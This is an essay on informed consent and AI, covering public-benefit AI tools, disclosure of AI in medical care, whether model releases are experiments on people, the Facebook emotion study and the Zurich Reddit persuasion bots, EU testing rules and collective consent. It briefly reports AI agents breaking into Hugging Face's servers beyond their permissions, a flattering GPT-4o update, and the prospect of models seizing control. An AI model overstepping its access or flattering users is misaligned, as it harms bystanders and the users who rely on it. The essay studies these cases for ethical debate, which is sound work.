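People who depend on public benefits could lose the most by refusing an AI product. By January 2027, 44 American states must recheck whether millions of people qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Roles for AI in Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements* (Mello and Nagireddy, 2026) reports that six state agencies have decided to use AI tools for this work and 21 states are considering it. A claimant can't apply to a competing agency. Unless the state offers another way to apply, she has to sign to get health insurance, so her signature doesn't show that she accepts the software.

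A 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority, which Pistilli and Trevelin describe, helps explain the difference. The authority found that Facebook dominated the country's social media market and had abused its position by making users let it collect their data from other services and websites. Facebook hadn't threatened anyone, but it could demand so much because people had no comparable alternative. By similar reasoning, a chatbot company with strong competitors can fairly tell customers to take its product or leave it, but a school or a benefits agency can't.

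### Must a doctor mention the model?

Patients often do not know whether there is any AI in their care to refuse. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 46% were unsure whether their doctors had ever used AI in their care.

Laws differ on whether patients must be told that AI is involved in their care. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that American consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases. Exceptions include when a patient asks and when the AI's role is material to a treatment decision. European rules are stricter. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when patients interact directly with an AI system, and Italian law requires it whenever AI plays a part in their care, according to *Artificial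 Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

The usual case for disclosure relies on the reasonable-patient standard. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cites surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to know. If so many people would think differently about their care, the information looks material. Disclosure also has a practical benefit, because a patient who knows that AI helped read her scan can ask better questions, get a second opinion or report a mistake that nobody else would notice.

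Surveys of what patients want to know are weaker evidence of materiality than they appear, because the legal standard concerns what patients need to know to make a decision. Pew Research Center found that 81% of people think a provider should tell them about AI that makes a diagnosis, but 56% say the same about AI that schedules appointments. Presumably, few of that 56% would refuse an operation because AI had scheduled it.

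The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025) denies that doctors have a general duty to tell patients when they use machine learning. His paper *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* considers tools that advise a doctor and don't change after approval. Defenders of disclosure point out that these tools can fail in a new hospital or work less well for some ethnic groups. Hatherley replies that a hospital should restrict or stop using a tool with serious faults of this kind rather than ask patients to accept them. He adds that doctors don't warn patients about their own unconscious biases, which also cause harm.

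Hatherley's reply to the risk argument assumes that a risk is either too small to mention or too large to allow, but the risk in Canterbury's operation was neither. Similarly, a diagnostic tool might be good enough to use but still miss enough cancers that a patient would want a second opinion. His position is stronger when the tool doesn't make the doctor's judgement riskier. Doctors already use software to read heart traces without discussing it with patients, and few patients seem to be worse off for it.

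Hatherley also examines a right to refuse AI that the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed. They think patients may refuse it because of rational concerns about the future of society, such as the fear that AI will take control of important institutions. Hatherley objects that this would let people refuse any medical practice they had a rational concern about. But a competent patient can already refuse treatment for almost any reason. She can't always insist that the hospital provide an alternative without AI, though, and a concern about society's future doesn't seem enough to oblige the hospital to provide one.

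### Whose job is it to make the tool safe?

The lawyer and bioethicist Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex London, who defends the use of treatments that nobody can explain, argue in Bioethics Today that disclosure can shift a hospital's duty onto its patients. Hospitals don't ask patients to approve their standards for sterilising an operating theatre, and a patient's signature wouldn't excuse a dirty one. If a doctor has good reason to think an AI tool is faulty, asking for consent doesn't make it acceptable to use.

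They compare a chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment with an alert in a hospital's records system that identifies patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients can reasonably disagree about whether they want to talk to the chatbot, so the clinic should let them choose. Neither patients nor doctors can usually opt out of the alert, so offering a choice would be a pretence. Both tools need good evidence that they are safe, effective and fair before anyone uses them or asks which of them a patient should decide about.

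Spector-Bagdady and London also criticise what they call "front-door consent", in which patients must accept a long list of conditions or go elsewhere for care. If a hospital added a line about AI to that list, patients would have to sign it to be treated there.

Their argument shows that disclosure can't replace testing, but not that hospitals may keep quiet about tools they have tested, and they set aside best practice for disclosure. The argument also doesn't apply to people who bypass hospitals. A quarter of American adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and no hospital has checked those answers or decided whether the model is good enough for diagnosis.

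### Telling patients how well it works

A doctor who discloses that she used AI still can't explain how an opaque model reached its answer. The philosopher Sam Director thinks she doesn't need to. According to the University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025), he distinguishes "first-order consent", where the patient can learn the reasoning behind a recommendation, from "higher-order consent", where the patient learns how reliable the AI is. He argues that higher-order consent is compatible with opaque models and morally worthwhile. Svensson (2023), in *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?*, similarly proposes telling patients what role the AI plays in their care, provided that their choice remains voluntary.

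*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* outlines a consent conversation that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor says that an AI system will assist her and that a human remains responsible. She then spends half a minute explaining what the system is for and where it is weak, for instance in patients over 75. The patient explains this back in her own words and can choose a human-only assessment without penalty. The conversation is hardly too long for a doctor to fit in, but a human-only assessment requires someone to be available to do it.

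Reliability figures help patients only if they measure what patients need to know. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes a study in Tanzania in which researchers tested software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays and reported a result of 0.84. This means that if the software compared a random person who had the disease with a random person who didn't, it would give the sick person the higher score 84% of the time. A patient needs to know how often the software misses the disease, which can't be worked out from the 0.84 alone because it depends on the score at which the clinic decides to investigate further.

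Brown and Yamoah report that patients in these screening programmes aren't told that software has analysed their X-rays and have no formal way to ask for a human check. They want both to change. Offering a human alternative may be difficult, however, because clinics use the software where radiologists are scarce, and a patient who turned it down might get no reading at all. Her acceptance can still be voluntary, since the software gives her an option she didn't have before, but she can't accept it if she doesn't know it is being used.

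Director's approach works best for a tool like this, which does one job and stays the same. A general-purpose chatbot has no single error rate that a doctor or company could report.

### Which uses can people validly accept?

A competent adult can consent to a chatbot's help with letters, translations or computer code if she can check the results and would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. She needs to know that it makes things up and may agree with her too readily. The company should tell her about any change that would matter to her, and let her stop using the product and keep her work. These modest conditions don't require anyone to understand the whole model, so Step 2 of Yampolskiy's argument is too demanding for uses like these.

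Medical uses need evidence as well as a warning. In a pilot programme that Utah announced in January 2026, an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 chronic-condition drugs at patients' request. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) notes that physicians check the agent's decisions at first. A patient who requests a renewal knows what she is asking for, and the early checks could produce the error rate that later patients would need. Someone who describes chest pain to a general chatbot has no comparable figure. She can still choose to take the risk, but if she believes that doctors have tested the chatbot for this purpose, she is making the kind of error that Keren and Lev think invalidates consent.

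Companion apps are a harder case, because a person who has grown attached to one may not be able to tell whether it is good for her. Her consent is more credible if she reconsiders it from time to time, preferably with someone who isn't selling the product. Steinberg's institutional protections would also be valuable here, since an outside body could look for harms that satisfied users don't report.

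The user of an AI agent has to consent to a set of permissions. She can let it read her calendar but not her bank account, and require her approval for each payment. As long as those limits hold, she knows roughly what she is risking. After the attack on Hugging Face, a warning must include the chance that the agent will exceed its permissions. She can accept that risk for her own files, but not for the files of a stranger whose computer the agent might enter.

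## Is releasing an AI model to the public an experiment on people?

Yampolskiy called the release of advanced AI an experiment on eight billion people. Since the Nuremberg Code, researchers have needed consent from the people they experiment on, but companies have never needed the public's consent to sell kettles, films or cars. If releasing a frontier model is research on people, research ethics strongly supports step 1 of the argument. If it is only the sale of a new and poorly understood product, Yampolskiy needs another reason to think people must consent first.

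### What American law counts as research

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Knowledge is generalisable if it holds beyond the people or product studied. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) draws on the same definition to decide who counts as a participant in an AI study.

Suppose a company launches a chatbot, then reads the complaints, counts the subscribers and fixes the faults. The company learns from the public, but the launch is not research because the company designed it to make money. This holds however dangerous the product is and however little its maker understands it, because the definition of research depends on purpose.

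An A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live users, comes closer to being an experiment. The company assigns users to a version at random and measures what they do, much as researchers do in a drug trial. If it only wants to know which version keeps more subscribers, this is probably product development. If it wants to show how flattery affects people in general, it is doing research. The users' experience could be identical in both cases. This definition of research therefore gives companies a perverse incentive to present their tests as private business and keep the findings to themselves.

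OpenAI has a policy of releasing models in steps to learn from their use. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest, so that it and others could look for misuse along the way. It later called this approach "iterative deployment". In April 2023, it wrote that even extensive testing could not predict every way people would use or abuse its models, and that learning from real use was therefore critical to making them safer. OpenAI thus states an intention to learn, and lessons about how people get round safeguards would be useful beyond one product. But most such releases have no hypothesis, comparison group or planned end, and their main purpose is still to provide a product. The GPT-2 release is the closest to research, since OpenAI published a report on what it learned from it. Later releases look more like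 ordinary product launches, though the company also hopes to learn from them.

Classifying the release of an AI model as research would have limited legal effect. The federal rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it usually doesn't apply to a company spending its own money, although Maryland applies the same standards to all research on people in the state. The rule also protects only "human subjects", roughly the living people about whom an investigator obtains information. Patients would not qualify if someone else's AI agent broke into their hospital's computers.

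Even where the rule applies, an ethics committee can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. Under the rule, committees should also exclude the long-range effects of applying a study's findings when they assess its risks. A committee reviewing a frontier model might therefore exclude some of the effects that most worry critics.

AI researchers often fail to report consent even when they are plainly doing research on people. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, used a language model to check the papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of the papers collected new data from people, and of those, 17.5% reported obtaining consent. The rate was 43.8% at one conference and 2.6% at the other. Some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it, but reporting it is standard practice in psychology.

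### Society as a laboratory

The case for calling a release an experiment doesn't depend on the legal definition. The German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made it in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994), arguing that modern science carries out some of its research, with the accompanying risks, in society at large. A laboratory normally protects other people from a researcher's mistakes, but engineers can't test in one how a whole nuclear industry will perform over decades with tired operators and ageing pipes. They have to build and run the industry, and they may learn from an accident that their assumptions were wrong.

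The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), calls a technology experimental if people haven't operated it enough to readily judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know a good deal about running reactors but very little about storing waste safely for 10,000 years.

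Frontier models easily meet this description. Developers replace them every few months, so nobody gains long experience of any one model.

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, thinks technology companies have made experimenting on people normal. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she partly blames the habit of keeping software in "continual beta", which means releasing it unfinished and improving it by watching people use it. Her examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and a scheme in which African mobile phone companies offer their customers to firms that want to test financial products. She calls generative AI an extreme case because there is no formal process for considering the harm it might do. Students have used ChatGPT to cheat in exams, and lawyers have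 filed documents that cite invented cases.

The refugee camps are Linnet Taylor's strongest example, because people who depend on aid can hardly refuse the system that delivers it. The cheating students and careless lawyers, by contrast, chose to use the product, and they would have damaged other people's trust even if nobody had been studying them. Their cases support her demand that authorities hold companies accountable, but would support it equally well if OpenAI had never collected any data on its users.

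Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026 that everyone is a guinea pig in "an enormous experiment" run by about a dozen people, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. He complained that makers of aircraft, buildings and medicines have to show independent evaluators that their products are safe, while AI companies do much of their own evaluation.

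Bengio's comparison supports independent inspection much better than individual consent. Passengers and people who live under flight paths rely on a regulator to check an aircraft's design, and aren't asked to approve it themselves. Bengio proposes independent oversight and a coalition of countries to guide the technology, neither of which involves asking each person affected for permission.

### Is selling the same as studying?

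Every new product teaches its maker something. A bakery that sells a rye loaf for a month learns whether its customers like rye, but nobody thinks this is the kind of experiment that requires their consent. The early sociologist Albion Small, whom van de Poel quotes, saw experiments throughout society and remarked that social scientists mostly have theirs arranged for them. Every new law and every new suburb is an experiment in this broad sense, which does not imply that anyone needs consent.

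The Belmont Report, which helped make consent central to research ethics, says that a procedure is not research merely because it is new or untested, although researchers should study radically new procedures early to find out whether they are safe and effective. The report expressly sets no policy on "social experimentation", because the problems might differ too much from those of medical and behavioural research. It therefore leaves open whether its principles apply to cases like the public release of an AI model.

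There is good reason to treat studying people differently from selling to them, because a researcher's aims can conflict with the interests of the people she studies. In a drug trial, she gives some sick volunteers a placebo because the study needs a comparison, even if the drug would be better for them. A baker has no such reason to give half his customers a worse loaf. Customers also know that a seller wants their money, and consumer law protects them, whereas patients may assume that everything a doctor does is for their benefit.

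AI companies don't fall clearly on either side of this distinction. A company that runs an A/B test gives some users a version that may be worse, to find out whether it is. It also trains later models on what users do, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. To that extent, the company is using its customers to learn, and it should tell them so. But the conflict of interest is about how the company treats its users and has little to do with whether the model might one day help someone build a weapon.

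*Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, argues that being experimental is a matter of degree, and that new technologies can affect people at least as much as medical treatments do, so they deserve equally strict controls. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, similarly compares the iPhone to a medical treatment, noting that if Steve Jobs had been launching a revolutionary cancer drug, the public would have insisted on about a decade of trials first.

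This argument is persuasive, but it is about the size of the effects and would be just as strong without the word "experiment". Trials are also a different safeguard from consent. The iPhone could have gone through ten years of trials without the bystanders it later affected agreeing to anything.

Calling a careless release an experiment can even make it sound better than it is. An experiment usually has a question, a way to measure the answer and a point at which to stop. A company that carelessly releases a model may have none of these, and so may expose people to risk without making sure anyone learns from it.

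### Facebook's emotion study and the Reddit bots

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw from their friends. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word. Facebook hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another, and compared each with a control group for which it hid posts at random. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014.

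People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, and the same was true of negative posts and words. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. The experiment showed that moods, or at least emotional words, can spread between people who never meet.

None of the users knew they were taking part. The paper claimed that they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University's ethics board decided it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data and the academics saw only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern. It said that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rule, but that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

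The Facebook study was research by any reasonable definition, and a general agreement to terms of service is poor evidence that anyone consented to it. It was also fairly harmless. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended it partly by arguing that Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, without anyone knowing how those choices affected their mood. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), by Meyer and colleagues, reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants and found that people often disapprove of a randomised comparison between two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. It is odd to think it unfair for a company to compare two policies on people without asking them, yet be content when it imposes one of those policies on everyone without testing it.

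Facebook's study fits the definition of research better than GPT-4o's flattering update does, because the study's purpose was to learn something about people in general. But the study reached far fewer people than the update and had a tiny effect, so the definition is a poor basis for rules that are meant to depend on how dangerous something is.

The second study involved far fewer people but caused more anger. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments from accounts that appeared to belong to humans, although the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some comments claimed to come from a rape victim, a trauma counsellor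 or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics of the person being answered from that person's earlier posts. In their instructions to the model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. They told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data. The moderators complained, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish. The university said that its ethics committee, whose advice was not binding, had warned them beforehand that the study was exceptionally challenging and had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's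 rules.

Society needs to know how persuasive AI can be, as the Zurich team argued. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without sending anyone a comment. An offline test may be less realistic, but it could have answered much of the question without anyone confiding in an invented rape victim.

The worst feature of the Zurich study was its deception, which would have been just as wrong in an advertising campaign by a company with no interest in learning anything. But users of a typical chatbot know that they are talking to an AI. The two cases therefore don't show that openly releasing a model wrongs people in the way that a secret study does.

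### Consent for the test, none for the product

European law distinguishes between testing an AI system and selling it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some systems as "high-risk", including software that sorts job applications. Article 60 lets developers test many of these systems on real people before putting them on the market. The authorities must approve the testing plan, and the test can normally last up to six months, with one possible six-month extension. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and people can leave at any time without giving a reason.

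Article 61 requires participants to consent to the test. The developer must explain the test's nature, aims, duration and possible inconvenience, the right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must also record the consent and give the participant a copy. In law enforcement, consent is not required if asking for it would prevent the test.

A developer would therefore need a job applicant's agreement before testing new software on her application. Once the software is on the market, an employer can use it on her without her agreement, though the Act requires the employer to tell her. The duties on high-risk products do not apply until December 2027.

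The usual justification for relaxing the rules once a product is finished is that it deserves more trust than a prototype. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. This justification is sensible, although for most kinds of high-risk system, including recruitment software, the maker carries out the assessment itself. The rules in medicine relax much less, because a patient who consents to an experimental drug in a trial can still refuse it after a regulator has approved it. The job applicant is treated more like a pedestrian, who never consents to the brakes on other people's cars and relies on someone having checked them.

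The EU AI Act's consent rules for real-world testing mostly don't apply to frontier models. A general-purpose chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful, so a developer can offer it to the public without an Article 60 test. The Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, but not to ask the public for consent. As a result, a few hundred job applicants in a supervised trial have a right to consent that hundreds of millions of chatbot users lack.

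### Van de Poel's alternative to individual consent

Van de Poel accepts that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society but denies that it needs everyone's informed consent. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. Van de Poel doubts that better prediction will be enough, and prefers to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct mistakes while they are small. He takes this approach from thinkers such as Karl Popper, who preferred small social reforms, which people could learn from, to revolutionary ones.

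In a 1983 textbook, the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had already compared engineering to social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the test. Van de Poel gives several reasons for rejecting it. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if someone could ask them all, a single refusal would block the technology, however much it might help others. This problem is less common in medicine, where patients usually bear the risks themselves, than with a chemical plant, which could explode and kill a whole neighbourhood. And the information people would need to give informed consent sometimes doesn't exist.

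That last reason is very close to Yampolskiy's premise that nobody understands frontier models. Yampolskiy concludes that releasing them is wrong, while van de Poel concludes that individual consent is the wrong test.

Martin and Schinzinger tried to save their proposal by letting a group of people with similar interests and exposure consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel points out that if the group had to be unanimous, one member could still block everything. He doubts that a majority decision would really be informed consent, though it might be justified in some other way.

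To find a replacement, he went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US federal rule article by article. He sorted their requirements under four principles common in bioethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He then adapted the requirements to technology, which gave him sixteen conditions.

Seven of the conditions aim to prevent harm. Before releasing a technology, people should use every other reasonable means of learning about its risks, such as laboratory tests. They should then contain the risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, monitor the results, and be able and willing to change course or stop. They should also avoid becoming dependent on one technology and preserve society's ability to cope with surprises. Two more conditions require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities.

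Van de Poel replaces individual consent with four conditions. The people affected should have information about the experiment, some influence over it and a way to withdraw from it, and "democratically legitimized bodies" should approve it. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's good, so the last three conditions are protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

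Van de Poel weakened some rules in adapting them, including the Nuremberg Code's limits on deadly experiments and the federal requirement that risks be reasonable in relation to benefits. He asks only that people contain the risks as far as is reasonable and can reasonably expect some benefit. He explains that nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to rule out particular harms or weigh all its risks against its benefits. This is realistic, but it means that the less people know about a technology, the less they have to show that its benefits justify its risks. Yampolskiy would surely object that ignorance should make the test harder to pass.

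### Which conditions do current releases meet?

The GPT-4o episode suggests that developers' strongest point as experimenters is their ability to stop. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering update quickly because the model ran on the company's own computers. But a company can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

OpenAI did worse at trying other means first, since the public in effect ran a test for flattery that the company could have run itself. The release was not usefully gradual either, because the update reached everyone within two days, which left OpenAI little time to act on the first users' complaints before the rest received it. GPT-2's nine-month release came much closer to what van de Poel recommends.

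Monitoring is strong inside the companies but weak outside them, and the division of responsibilities is unclear. Linnet Taylor objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely even though they are the subjects of the experiment. She also observes that companies are building generative AI into the basic layers of other software, where people would struggle to avoid it. That makes it hard for society to change course or for any one person to withdraw.

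Companies don't always publish information about AI risks where the people at risk will see it. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic, in the preliminary prospectus it filed in October 2026 before offering its shares to the public, acknowledges that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks and that its safeguards may not prevent them all. A prospectus is meant to warn people who might lose money on the shares. People who use Claude, and people who don't but could still be affected by it, have at least as good a reason to want that warning.

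The conditions on approval and compensation are the furthest from being met. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the GPT-4o update, and METR's evaluations are not formal oversight. Even customers usually accept terms that limit what the company owes them, and bystanders have no contract with it.

Van de Poel's approach relies on learning from mistakes, which works only if people survive them and can put them right. This limitation is especially serious for AI. He warns against giving too much attention to dramatic but unlikely scenarios such as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with that scenario, later agreed that it was unlikely. But Hubinger and some of his colleagues at Anthropic still take the risk from AI very seriously, so it is harder to dismiss on the same grounds. If they are right, van de Poel's conditions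 on containing and reversing harm would count against building the most dangerous systems, even if everyone had consented.

Researchers limit a drug's danger by testing it on a few people before giving it to thousands. An AI agent's danger depends at least as much on what it can do and which computers it can reach as on how many people use it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when they had no customers.

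## Can a developer be required to get consent from everyone its system may harm?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in. Most people whom a powerful AI system could harm have not agreed to the risk either. They are third parties, who neither built the system nor chose to use it, and its customers cannot consent for them. According to step 1 of the argument, exposing people to serious risk is permissible only with their informed consent, so the developer would have to get consent from all of them.

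### The taxi and the bridge

The case for asking for consent is easiest to see in a small group. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with his two closest family members. As they approach a canal, the bridge starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

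Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5. The release would give many millions of people a useful product, with some chance that the model would take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone. Häggström notes that nobody has a reliable probability for this catastrophe, that the driver endangers four people whereas Altman endangers eight billion, and that the driver at least asked his passengers, while Altman asked almost nobody. He thinks all these differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

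The lack of permission clearly does. The lack of a probability does so only if the risk might be high, and a passenger who couldn't tell whether it was one in a hundred or one in a trillion might reasonably hesitate over what to say. The larger stakes also include larger benefits. As Häggström says, five minutes is insignificant next to the good GPT-5 might do.

GPT-5 came out that month without a catastrophe, but this no more vindicates the decision than a safe landing would vindicate the driver.

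Häggström finds a precedent for risking everyone's lives in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and asked for more research. The physicists were in a better position because they could calculate the answer from what they knew about atoms, and later work confirmed it. OpenAI had no comparable theory of what its model would do.

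The taxi example leaves out third parties. If all the passengers agreed to jump, the ship's crew could still complain that nobody had asked them. People who have never used a frontier model are more like the crew than the passengers, and there are far too many of them to ask.

### One refusal would stop everything

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in medicine, informed consent gives a single non-expert a veto. Martin and Schinzinger were among those who tried to extend informed consent to engineering, but van de Poel rejected their proposal. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) examines how well consent can legitimise the risks of new technology.

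The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that attempts to require informed consent from everyone affected fail, and Häggström largely accepts his argument. If everyone affected may refuse, the rule in effect bans any project that affects many people. If they may not refuse, the procedure is not informed consent, because, in Hansson's words, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

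Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant near 10,000 people, and each person has an independent 99.9% chance of agreeing. On average, ten will refuse. The chance that everyone agrees is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. For a 50% chance that everyone agrees, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below one in 14,000. With eight billion people, it would have to be below one in 11 billion.

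Neighbours talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent. Agreement could spread among them and make unanimity more likely. But once they know that one refusal can block the plant, somebody may hold out for a large payment. In any case, a developer could never collect eight billion valid agreements, because many of those people are small children.

Like van de Poel, Hansson doubted that anyone could identify everybody affected. He also objected that seeking consent means asking people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they may want to help design a better one. For instance, someone who would refuse an AI agent with unrestricted internet access might accept one without it. Hansson conceded that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individuals, such as its customers and employees.

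A defender of step 1 could reply that a project is wrong if nobody can get everyone's consent to it. The taxi case gives this reply some support. One passenger's refusal should be enough to rule out the jump even if the others are eager, and it is hard to see why adding more passengers would weaken her claim.

Her refusal is decisive partly because it delays the others by only five minutes. If another passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, his interest in jumping would be as strong as hers in staying put. Among eight billion people, some will always be in each position. If everyone had a veto, anyone content with the present could block a new technology that other people might die without.

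Jukka Varelius, a Finnish philosopher who defended collective informed consent in 2008 and 2009, tries to solve this problem by giving up the universal veto. He thinks vetoes are sometimes suitable for groups, but that otherwise each person's power over a decision should depend on how much she has at stake. He notes that it would be strange if a landowner could veto the use of land that means nothing to him when other people need it to survive.

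This works quite well for AI's smaller harms. Someone whose job was at risk would have more say than someone who merely dislikes machine-written advertisements. It is much less helpful with the risk of extinction, where everyone stands to lose their life. Some seriously ill people might also die if AI that could have cured them came too late. Nobody knows how likely AI is to kill people or to cure them, so nobody can weigh these interests properly. Even if the weighing were fair, a person whom the others outweighed would not have consented.

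### Asking the world about its climate

Häggström suggests that the closest parallel to advanced AI in the literature on consent is perhaps geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Like an AI catastrophe, this would affect people who had no part in the decision and couldn't opt out.

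Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult the people affected wherever possible, and ideally get their prior informed consent. Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* notes that writers who demand consent to geoengineering rarely say which kind they mean, and examines three kinds.

A patient gives her surgeon explicit consent. Wong thinks nobody could get such consent from everyone geoengineering would affect, since some of them don't exist yet. It is also unclear how anyone could overcome the scientific ignorance about geoengineering, or how consent could be voluntary when people can't opt out. All these problems also arise for third parties affected by AI.

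Implied consent is consent that observers infer from people's behaviour in similar situations. If people accept the risks of driving, perhaps they have implicitly accepted any other technology that is about as dangerous. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of risk that works for both technologies, and assumes that people's values stay the same from one area of life to another. It would also leave the decision to the experts who measure the risk. This comparison can't be made for frontier models, because nobody knows whether their risks are similar to those of cars.

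Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were fully rational and the procedure favoured nobody. A developer could claim it without asking anyone, which makes it convenient but also suspicious. As Wong explains, critics reply that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. If rational people would have good reasons to accept a technology, those reasons can justify it without any appeal to consent. Rational people may also disagree because they want different lives. Even under fair conditions, someone who cares most about scientific discovery and someone who cares most about having useful work might accept very different risks from AI.

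Wong distinguishes between how consent could make a decision politically legitimate and how it could justify a risk to the particular people who bear it. He concentrates on legitimacy, and argues that people who insist on explicit consent usually assume a participatory democracy, in which everyone affected takes part in the decision. Someone who favours representative government might accept approval by legitimate institutions instead. So being unable to ask everyone doesn't by itself make a decision illegitimate.

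But an elected government can be legitimate and still wrongly endanger someone. Wong accepts that imposing a significant risk on people without their consent is wrong unless something else justifies it. Writing against a background of worsening climate change and slow action, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering "is not absolute" and that others can override a lack of consent. Anyone making the same argument for frontier AI would need to show that waiting is dangerous there too.

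### Why drivers don't have to ask

Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, and talking to a colleague might give him flu. Decker uses examples like these in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* to defend developing artificial general intelligence. He concludes that the risk of killing other people can't settle whether an act is wrong.

If everyone had a right not to be exposed to any risk by others, nearly all ordinary activity would violate it. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two solutions. One is to count a risk as a violation only above some threshold. The other is to let people infringe the right if they pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right seems untenable unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies and why.

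The utilitarian alternative is to permit any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, which would let a large enough gain for one person justify any loss to another (*Risk Ethics*, encyclopedia entry). It also treats risking one's own life as morally no different from risking a stranger's. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) looks for a middle way that respects both the people exposed to risks and the people who impose them. This seems the right approach, since a ban on driving would protect people but also take away an important freedom.

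A careful driver doesn't need each pedestrian's permission, partly because almost everyone gains from the roads, including people who don't drive but rely on ambulances and deliveries. Another reason is that most drivers endanger others about as much as others endanger them.

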